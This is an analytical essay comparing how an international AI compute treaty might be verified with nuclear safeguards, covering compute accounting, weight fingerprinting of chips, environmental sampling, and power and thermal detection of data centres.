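One reason a hidden project might not get the full saving is that some of it comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model called BERT for 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. A hidden project can save this way only if somebody else has already trained a better model that it can use, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

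The second reason is that some improvements may work better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to get the same result in a very small run, and about one twenty-sixth in a run 30 times larger. If most progress is like this, the measured savings came largely from companies doing ever larger training runs, and a project that stays small will save less.

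The experiments were far smaller than real training runs, though, and the paper's headline figures extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Researchers with little compute might also find better methods for small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this could happen under a long-term limit on compute, and notes that academic labs already do it to some extent. A treaty that capped training runs would push the whole field to look for such methods.

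### Keeping up with the frontier gets harder

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100e each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the most powerful data centre of 2026, Colossus 2, at 1.4 million H100e. A government that hid a cluster of 100,000 H100e in 2024 would therefore have had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity two years later. Epoch AI also projected that the largest training run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100e.

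The hidden project would fall behind more slowly than these figures suggest, as long as it could use everyone else's improvements in method. Suppose its cluster equals the frontier's at the start and never grows, frontier compute grows 5× a year, and better methods make all compute 10× more effective each year. After *t* years, the frontier's effective compute has grown by a factor of 50ᵗ and the hidden project's by 10ᵗ. The hidden project has reached the point where the frontier was after *s* years, where

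*50ˢ = 10ᵗ, so s = t × ln 10 / ln 50 ≈ 0.59t*

After two years, the project is about ten months behind. If it started with a tenth of the frontier's compute, it would be seven months behind at first and about 17 months behind after two years. If it could not use anyone else's improvements and made none of its own, it would be two years behind.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ten months of progress is therefore about four-fifths of that gap. Being that far behind is a real disadvantage but perhaps not a crippling one.

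All this assumes that rivals keep building larger models. If a treaty stopped them, a cheating government would again be aiming at a fixed level. As long as training methods kept improving, it would need fewer chips each year to overtake everyone who complied. So the penalty for competing at the frontier grows in an open race but could shrink under the kind of treaty that inspectors would enforce.

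Peter Barnett of MIRI sees this as a serious weakness in compute limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses a treaty that would ban training runs above a threshold and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Without the research restrictions, a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to prevent the same capability. If the compute needed fell 6× a year, the threshold would have to fall 216-fold in three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip was enough. The IAEA has never had this problem, because better centrifuges make uranium easier to enrich but do not reduce the amount a bomb needs.

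### Uranium keeps, but chips age

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 one of about 24,000 years. Stored plutonium needs some care because impurities build up in it, but a state can keep either material for decades and still make a bomb from it. A state running a slow covert project can therefore still use the material it produced in earlier years.

A chip kept in storage can still do the same calculations years later, but newer chips will do more. Calculations per chip have grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has about a third of the peak performance of the H100, from 2022. The Blackwell generation followed in 2024. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin,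 made up about a sixth of the company's revenue in its first quarter. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

Hidden chips also become a smaller part of the total. Imagine that a government had secretly set aside 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had by then sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the secret stock was 1% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a growth rate of 2.6× for compute capacity over a recent year. If that rate continued, the secret share would fall like this:

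| End of year | World stock (million H100e) | Secret share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1% |
| 2026 | 52 | 0.38% |
| 2027 | 135 | 0.15% |
| 2028 | 352 | 0.06% |

The growth may well slow. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and doubts that the frontier companies can keep up their pace for long unless the economy grows dramatically faster. If the world stock grew by only 1.5× a year, the secret share would still be about 0.3% at the end of 2028.

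A stock of chips intended for running AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, would lose its relative value faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in the year when raw compute grew 2.6×, so newer chips seem to have improved more at running agents than at plain arithmetic.

An old stock of chips becomes more useful over time for reaching a fixed level of capability. If methods improve 6× a year, the same 200,000 H100e could do as much in 2028 as 43 million could have done in 2025, assuming a project could have used that many at once. The stock is a poor investment in an open race, but a much better one for a government that expects a treaty to stop its rivals. Barnett warns that this could lead states to stockpile chips before a ban.

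### Is AI's value binary or continuous?

AI Frontiers, which published the commentary denying that AI has an excludable input, also argued that nuclear weapons have "binary" value, because a state either has them or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. It argued that AI, like aircraft carriers or electricity, has continuous value, which depends on how well it performs. If this is right, delay harms a hidden AI project much more than a hidden nuclear one, because a bomb acquired five years late is still a bomb, whereas rivals would have long since replaced an AI model that arrived that late.

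The claim is somewhat too strong for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, so they evidently thought numbers mattered. A state with only a few bombs might also lose them in a surprise attack. Still, the first bomb changes a state's position more than any later one.

One case in which AI's value might also be binary is a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model that could do this would be dangerous even if much better models existed. In 2025, AI Frontiers considered it uncertain whether such risks were real. If they are, the target is fixed and the penalty for hiding the training shrinks every year. Ho thinks that soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, the novices might have enough compute to train such models themselves.

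Unlike the 25 kg threshold for uranium, this one is unknown because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows what an AI system will be able to do before someone trains it. A covert project therefore can't work out in advance how many chips it needs, and inspectors can't be sure that a compute limit is low enough. Some thresholds also move. Breaking into computer systems should get harder as defenders use better AI to find and fix flaws, so an old model would gradually become less useful as a weapon, though biological defences probably improve more slowly.

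The other case is a race in which a small lead is decisive. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage and so make AI's value binary, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. The usual explanation for how a small lead could become lasting is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research well enough that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers.

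*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models when an intelligence explosion would happen. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks both have to improve. Each has a rate of return, which is the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

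Tadepalli's condition for an explosion does not include the number of chips, so in the model a small hidden cluster could set one off just as a large one could, though it would have fewer automated researchers and get there later. But the model includes only the compute that runs those researchers, not the compute for experiments or for training new models. Ho thinks fast progress is hard without larger training runs, so he leans against expecting an explosion. If he is right, hidden projects would be held back most, since they have the least room to grow.

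If a decisive lead is possible, a small hidden project is nearly worthless in an open race, because being ten months behind could mean losing altogether. A government in that race would do better to build openly at full scale and hide only what it was training. Under a treaty, the possibility of a decisive lead makes cheating more tempting, because the hidden project might have no competitors. A government that believed the lead would be permanent could accept almost any concealment penalty to gain it.

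Even then, AI would have no equivalent of the significant quantity. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every research task, and whether an explosion happens depends on how fast AI improves, not on whether it reaches a particular level. Barnett expects that governments may recognise such thresholds only after someone has crossed them.

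## Traces that identify an activity and traces that do not

A covert project can hide its building, or leave the building visible and hide what happens inside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate violations, because a government could break an AI treaty with a secret data centre or with a secret training run in a known one.

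Almost any trace can help inspectors find a hidden building, but to prove what the building is for, they need a trace that only the forbidden activity leaves. A warm roof shows that machines are running, but not what they do. A particle of highly enriched uranium shows that somebody enriched uranium, because none occurs in nature.

Plutonium production is easier to detect than enrichment, partly because reactors give off so much heat, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT (MIT News, *Explained*). A reprocessing plant is harder to spot than a reactor because from above it may look like any other industrial building, particularly if it is a converted factory (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*).

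| Facility | Can outsiders see it? | Trace that identifies the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Usually, by its shape and heat | Radioactive xenon and krypton |
| Reprocessing plant | Yes, but it may look like ordinary industry | Krypton-85, plutonium particles |
| Centrifuge plant | Small ones are easy to miss | Enriched uranium particles |
| Large data centre | Usually | None for training |

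Governments that cheated on the NPT mostly hid buildings, because misusing a declared plant was risky. An AI project would probably do better to hide what a visible building is used for.

### How a cotton cloth can expose a false declaration

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, air, soil or water and testing it for material that an activity has left behind. In the most reliable version, an inspector wipes a surface with a piece of cotton and sends the cotton to the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Staff there replace the sample's details with a code so that the 24 partner laboratories that share the work don't know which country it came from. The method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material.

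Analysts always examine individual particles, and often measure the whole sample as well. They check individual particles because one speck of weapon-grade uranium among thousands of natural ones barely changes the average. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 almost everywhere on Earth, so a particle well above that figure came from an enrichment plant, and one well below it came from uranium left over from enrichment.

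Inspectors first used cotton this way in Iraq in the 1990s, at a site destroyed by bombing. They wiped surviving items with towels and, according to the IAEA, found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Some of it was so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an old method thought to be no longer in use. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme.

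In 1992, samples showed that North Korea had falsely told the IAEA that it had reprocessed spent fuel once. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), the isotopes in the samples pointed to three separate campaigns. Plutonium can be dated because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated.

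The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. It declared 90 g, from damaged fuel. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the upper bound at 8.8 kg, nearly 100 times as much and slightly more than a significant quantity. Inspectors knew the declaration was false but not whether North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb.

Sampling can also reveal the misuse of a declared plant. If a plant's owner says that it makes reactor fuel enriched to 4%, but a cloth picks up particles at 60%, this would suggest undeclared enrichment. The usual laboratory analysis is expensive, and slow enough that a plant might produce a lot of material before the results came back. NEI Magazine describes a faster and cheaper method that Norm Anheier, a scientist at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, was developing. It uses a laser to vaporise particles and measure their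 enrichment.

### Traces fade with distance

Wiping surfaces with a cloth works only inside or very near the right building. To find an unknown site, inspectors would have to detect something that travels. For reprocessing, the best candidate is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spent fuel releases when a plant dissolves it. The gas is hard to capture, does not react with anything on the way, and has a half-life of 10.8 years.

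Kalinowski, Sartorius and colleagues (2004) measured how well this works, using weekly air samples from around the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany between 1985 and 1988. They calculated the chance of detecting the separation of 4 kg of plutonium a week, half a significant quantity:

| Distance from the plant | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% |
| 5 km | 70% |
| 39 km | 40% |
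| 130 km | 15% |

The false alarm rate was below 3.5% at distances up to 40 km. A covert plant might well work more slowly and release less gas.

Schoeppner considers taking samples at random places instead of at fixed stations. Taking about 50 samples a day across 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the United States or China, would give a 90% chance of finding a plant of significant size, but only about a 50% chance of finding one that separates one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Raising the chance of finding the smaller plant to 90% would take about 150 samples a day.

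The main obstacle to detecting secret reprocessing is the krypton-85 already in the air from more than seventy years of reprocessing, much of it lawful. Lawful plants make secret ones harder to detect even when they are thousands of kilometres apart. Schoeppner suggests ending civilian reprocessing so that the background can decay.

Uranium enrichment leaves less to find. If the gas in the centrifuges leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air to form fine particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound that only uranium processing produces. But leaks are rare and small. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) proposed looking for the plants that make the gas instead of the centrifuge plants that use it. A decade later he still hoped to develop cheap sensors, like small weather stations, that could detect the particles around a whole country, and he told MIT News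 that the sensitivity they would need was "exceedingly high".

Kemp (2016) reviewed the whole field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He gave cost, weak detectors and simple countermeasures among the reasons, and concluded that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. He credited ordinary intelligence work with the best insights into Iran's programme.

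Inspectors who know where to look may still be unable to detect an activity if they can't get close. Reprocessing waste gives off neutrinos, which pass through any wall. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* estimates that a one-ton detector placed 25 m from the waste of a full North Korean reactor core would need a year or two to detect it. At 100 m, the same detector would need 50 to 200 years, partly because of neutrinos from a working reactor nearby.

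### Training leaves no residue

Inspectors in a data centre have no equivalent of the cloth swipes that nuclear inspectors use to collect traces of uranium or plutonium. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same chips do both. The next job overwrites what a finished job left in the chips' memory. The lasting evidence is in stored records, the memories of staff and the model itself, and the operator controls the records and the model.

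While it is running, a training run looks different from many other computing jobs because its chips constantly exchange data and their power use can rise and fall together. But sensors can record this pattern only if someone installed them beforehand, and lawful training produces the same pattern.

Lawful training would make forbidden training hard for an inspector to identify, because a treaty that limited only the largest runs would allow many smaller ones. A permitted run and a forbidden one could use the same software, chips and data, and differ only in how long they lasted. Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem, since the same machines can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. But an inspector can tell from any particle of uranium how far it has been enriched, while a chip just used in a forbidden run is no different from one used all month to answer customers' questions.

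Hiding enrichment to weapon grade in a building that inspectors visit means removing particles too small to see, while hiding a training run there could mean little more than falsifying a log. This part of the concealment penalty is therefore far smaller for AI, unless inspectors can check the log.

### What a flagged site proves

Weak evidence is especially unhelpful when cheating is rare. In an invented example, one covert site lies among 1,000 similar data centres. Inspectors have a test that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it flags 0.9 guilty sites and 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

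*0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8%*

The false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A test that never missed a violator would raise the figure only to 2.0%, whereas fewer false alarms would change it completely:

| False alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

Air sampling for krypton-85 has the same weakness. Suppose one of 1,000 monitoring stations were 39 km from a covert reprocessing plant. If the detection rate were the 40% that Kalinowski and colleagues measured, and the false alarm rate were 3.5%, only about 1% of a week's alarms would be real.

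A poor test can still be useful for choosing which sites to visit. Fifty-one inspections are a lot, but the IAEA made at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared programme in about three years. The visits must be able to establish whether a site is in violation. If inspectors follow the 5% test with a second one that has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and also catches 90% of violators, a site that fails both has about a 94% chance of being a violator. Swipe samples at nuclear sites are probably about as accurate as this second test.

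For a data centre, the second test might be no better than the first. Two tests with 5% false alarms would bring the chance of guilt to about 24% only if their errors were independent, which they probably wouldn't be. A company that set off the first alarm by lawfully training a model would set off the second for the same reason.

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

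With 51 flagged data centres, quotas that small would be nearly useless. Three inspections a year would have about a 5% chance of reaching the violating site, and seven would have about a 12% chance.

### Accounting for uranium and accounting for compute

One objection to all this is that nuclear technology is dual-use too, and inspectors cope. At declared plants, they do so mainly by bookkeeping.

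Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the paperwork. From each facility's itemised list of nuclear material and its own measurements, the IAEA works out a balance:

*Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

The difference between recorded and measured nuclear material should be zero, apart from measurement error. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* expresses high confidence in the methods for checking declarations at declared sites, and treats undeclared stocks and production as a separate danger. Measurement error can still matter at very large plants. Schoeppner puts it at about 1% for a reprocessing plant that handles some 10 tons of plutonium a year, which is 100 kg, or about twelve significant quantities. This is one reason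 inspectors also use cameras and seals.

The equivalent for a data centre is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses in detail. Inspectors would estimate how much calculation the chips did over a period and subtract the amount needed for the jobs the operator declared. Any remainder would need an explanation.

An inspector who fails to weigh uranium in March can still weigh it in April, but nobody can check later what a chip was computing in March. The operator would therefore have to log its jobs as they ran.

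The inspectors would then have to check that the log was accurate, which they could do by repeating a sample of the work. At regular intervals during training, the operator would save the model and give inspectors a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Later, the inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved model to the next, and see whether they got the same hash.

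If 1% of the logged intervals are false, checking a random sample of 300 will expose at least one false interval with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample size needed is the same whether the log has a hundred thousand intervals or ten million.

But AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they round numbers as they go and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Over a long run, these small differences build up until the hashes no longer match, which would make honest operators look guilty. To prevent this, the operator can record which way its chips rounded borderline values, so that the inspectors' chips can do the same. Inspectors can reproduce a finished model's answers exactly if they know the hardware, software and weights, and how many requests the chips were processing together.

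Repeating the logged work shows only that the log is accurate, so inspectors also have to rule out work that was never logged. This is probably the weakest part of compute accounting. Chips in a big training run never reach their theoretical peak, and how close they get depends on the skill of the engineers. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips declares jobs that account for 30% of peak, when its engineers can reach 40%. The accounts would look complete, but a quarter of the real capacity, equivalent to 25,000 chips, would be free for hidden work, a much larger gap than the 1% error in plutonium accounting.

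Power meters and other sensors would narrow the gap, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both the sensors and the estimates of achievable performance as unfinished research. It also lists devices that would record the traffic between chips, and small "trusted clusters" that both sides could guard while they reran the work. In July 2025, the paper judged that states could eventually build several independent layers of checks, but that a cheater could probably get round the technical ones until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were closest to being ready.

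The field has grown since then but still looks young. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on evidence about AI systems that outsiders could trust. Their subjects included sensors, rerunning calculations, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. An earlier workshop on treaty verification had about 40 participants, and nacicankaya called it the first of its kind in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

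Some simpler steps face political obstacles. Krawec considered 24 IAEA tools and rated the feasibility of a data-centre hardware inventory as low, because no international body has the power to demand one. The location checks that Nvidia will require of foreign cloud companies won't show what the chips are computing.

### Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets

Better checks would not be enough if governments refused to allow them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can learn enough about compliance without learning too much else.

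Nuclear inspectors can learn how far a plant has enriched uranium by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth, which reveals little about how the centrifuges work. The plant's owner can also cover sensitive equipment during a visit. In a data centre, by contrast, the evidence inspectors need is often itself secret. To rerun part of a training run, they need the code, the data and the weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal.

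Most of the proposed checks are meant to show whether an operator is complying without revealing its secrets. Hashes let an operator commit to a log without handing it over, and a guarded cluster could rerun the work and report only whether the results matched. Daley, who applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, doubts that this removes the problem. Hiding more from inspectors leaves more doubt about compliance, and political opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis tools would help inspectors catch cheating, but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records.

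Subtle cheating is easier with AI training than with a nuclear programme because refusing an inspection is less suspicious. Kemp expected that if Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, other countries would presume the worst. A government that refused to let inspectors rerun its best model would have a good excuse, because an honest government would also be reluctant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions the option of making refusal itself a violation, but governments with valuable models might not sign such a treaty.

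### Can a finished model betray its origin?

A model may carry traces of its training run even if the data centre keeps none. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported signs of banned Nvidia chips in six Chinese models. The study, by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used only the weights the companies had published.

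The method relies on how software fills the model with random-looking numbers before training begins. A formula generates the numbers from a starting value, called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. To speed this up, the chip divides the job among many parallel workers, which take turns filling the places in order. With four workers, the first one fills places 1, 5 and 9, while with three it fills places 1, 4 and 7. Where the numbers end up therefore depends on the number of workers, which depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, while its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

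Training changes most of a model's initial weights, but some only slightly. For example, weights for words that never appeared in the training data stay almost exactly where they started. DePue's team searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the team then tested this combination on weights they had kept out of the search.

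Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, which companies can't export to China without a US licence. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips, as did the newest models that the team could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several others.

The method seems to make few errors, as it gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware. That record is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Accidental matches are a much smaller worry. Among 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, whereas the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

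The more serious risk is that something other than a Blackwell chip produced the same pattern. DePue's team found one candidate, an unusually configured AMD chip, which US rules also restrict. They could rule it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips would have produced different results for 377 of the values they checked, and the published weights matched Nvidia's in 363 cases and AMD's in none. They couldn't rule it out for the other five models but consider it very unlikely.

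The pattern identifies the chips that created the starting numbers. A company could have done the training on different chips, though it would have had little reason to. The pattern also does not show where the chips were, and Chinese firms could rent Blackwell chips abroad. Unemployment Labs therefore does not claim that anyone broke export rules.

A bigger limitation for catching covert projects is that the method needs the model's weights. These companies had at most a purchase to hide, while a government breaking a treaty could keep its model secret. Now that the method is public, the government could also avoid leaving the pattern with almost no effort by creating the starting numbers on different hardware, which is far easier than removing krypton-85 from a reprocessing plant's exhaust.

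The estimated size of the training runs also makes them hard to detect through compute accounting. DePue's team calculated that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, although its upper estimate for one model is 8,000. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, 3,000 would be 3% of capacity, well within the 25% that the operator in the earlier example could hide by understating its engineers' skill.

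Model traces could still help inspectors check a declaration. If a government handed over a model that it said it had trained on a particular cluster of Hopper chips, a Blackwell pattern in the weights would contradict that claim, much as the age of North Korea's plutonium contradicted the country's declaration.

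## Electricity, heat and splitting a project across sites

A building full of centrifuges or chips turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A covert project therefore has to hide both its power use and its heat for as long as it runs. Either can lead inspectors to a building they did not know about.

Sites that use more power are harder to hide. An enrichment plant big enough for a small weapons programme uses about as much power as a supermarket, while the largest AI data centres use as much as a city.

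### How much power a bomb and a model need

Producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gives 202 SWU for each kilogram enriched to 93%, or 5,050 SWU for 25 kg.

The World Nuclear Association puts the electricity that a modern centrifuge plant needs at 40 to 50 kWh per SWU. At the higher figure, a plant that produces one bomb's worth a year has an average power of

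*5,000 SWU × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kW*

This is about what a dozen electric kettles draw. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, needs about 2,400 kWh per SWU (Bernstein, 2001, *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*). The same calculation gives 1.4 MW, nearly 50 times as much.

Published estimates of centrifuge electricity use differ. Holdren gives 100 to 150 kWh per SWU, while Bernstein wrote that centrifuges use about a tenth as much as diffusion, which would be 240 kWh. Even the higher figure would raise the average power to no more than 137 kW, so the difference hardly affects the comparison with AI.

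A state that starts with enriched uranium needs less power still, because most of the work goes into the early stages of enrichment. By Holdren's figures, making a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium from reactor fuel at 5% takes 58 SWU, compared with 202 from natural uranium, so one bomb a year needs about 8 kW. Starting from uranium at 60%, the level Iran had reached by 2025, one bomb a year needs less than 1 kW.

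An AI project needs far more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.112 million H100e of chips and draws 946 MW, or about 0.85 kW per H100e. At that rate, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 425 MW. Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 50%, bringing the total to roughly 510 to 640 MW.

Smaller projects can still produce good models. The six Chinese models that Will DePue's team matched to Blackwell chips each took an estimated 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, one Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kW, or about 2 kW per chip. Each training run would therefore have needed between 1 and 6 MW.

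| Project | Power |
|---|---|
| One bomb a year by centrifuge | 29 kW |
| One bomb a year by diffusion | 1.4 MW |
| 3,000 Blackwell chips | 6 MW |
| 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips | 425 MW |

The AI figures are for computing equipment at full capacity, and data centres typically average 60 to 80% of that. Even so, one rack of chips could use as much power as five centrifuge plants that each enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The project with 500,000 H100e would draw about 15,000 times as much power as one such plant, and the one with 3,000 Blackwell chips about 200 times as much.

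Electricity is a small part of the cost of either project. At the US industrial price of 10 cents per kWh, a centrifuge plant would use about $25,000 of electricity to enrich the uranium for one bomb. ChinaTalk estimates that three years of power for a 400 MW data centre in the United States would cost just under $600 million, compared with $5.6 billion for its chips. The extra cost of secrecy comes from hiding the power use, which the price of electricity doesn't cover.

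### Enrichment was once as hard to hide

The contrast with AI applies to centrifuges, not to uranium enrichment in general. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as saying that in 1945 the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp adds that by the 1960s a few dozen people could have built a centrifuge plant that produced enough material for one bomb a year, fitted in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

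*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that secret programmes using them are extremely hard to detect.

Diffusion plants also could not be small. Each stage of a diffusion plant raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.004 at most, while a centrifuge raises it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Early centrifuges could reach weapon grade in 30 to 40 stages, but the diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000. The 1.4 MW figure is therefore only one bomb's share of a large plant's power, and nobody could have built a working diffusion plant that used so little.

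A diffusion plant used about 10,000 W per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 W, similar to a restaurant's kitchen and dining room combined. A government that could only enrich by diffusion would have much the same problem as one trying to hide a large data centre. The programmes of Iran and Libya came after centrifuge designs had spread, so they provide little evidence of how well a government can hide a project that uses hundreds of megawatts.

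### Estimating a data centre's power from outside

Most of what the public knows about the power of AI data centres comes from photographs of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images by its combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of emergency diesel generators, and an electrical substation. China often encloses its substations in buildings, which makes them harder to recognise. Hot countries may do so too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

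The next step is to count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove, so:

*Computing power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow given in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same cooling capacity.

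The method is usually less precise than that. Depending on how the owner runs the fans, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate. But Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, and it expects four out of five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

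Permits can narrow the range of power estimates, because a US company usually needs an air quality permit for its generators, and the application lists their number and power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A covert project would not file an honest application, so outsiders would have to rely mostly on images.

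Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Power draw alone also leaves a wide range of possible computing capacity. A site that draws 170 MW could hold about 200,000 H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws about as much power but holds an estimated 81,000 H100e, because its chips are less efficient.

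Outsiders can also learn a lot about a site in a country with few public permits, as they did at Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. In satellite images, blurred colours on some of the fans showed that they were turning, and a later image showed water vapour above the cooling towers. Huawei was not trying to hide the site, but a government that was would still have faced 20 months of visible construction before it could train anything there, whereas a centrifuge hall can go into an existing building.

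### Thermal images

Satellites can also measure roof temperatures. Bernstein tested this on the Portsmouth diffusion plant with two Landsat 5 images, whose thermal pixels were 120 m across. The roofs of the three main buildings were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the surrounding area on a cold, breezy day in 1991, and 18 to 22 °C warmer on a calm day in 1994.

Between 1991 and 1994, the operators shut down about 90% of the stages in one building. Its roof was less than 1 °C cooler than the warmest building's in 1991 and 4 °C cooler in 1994, but image processing could have caused about 2 °C of the difference. Bernstein concluded that thermal images could very likely show whether a large diffusion plant was running, but was not certain that they would reveal the shutdown of a single building. Only 50 of about 200 archived images were usable, because the rest were cloudy or corrupted. An owner could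 also alter a roof's temperature on purpose.

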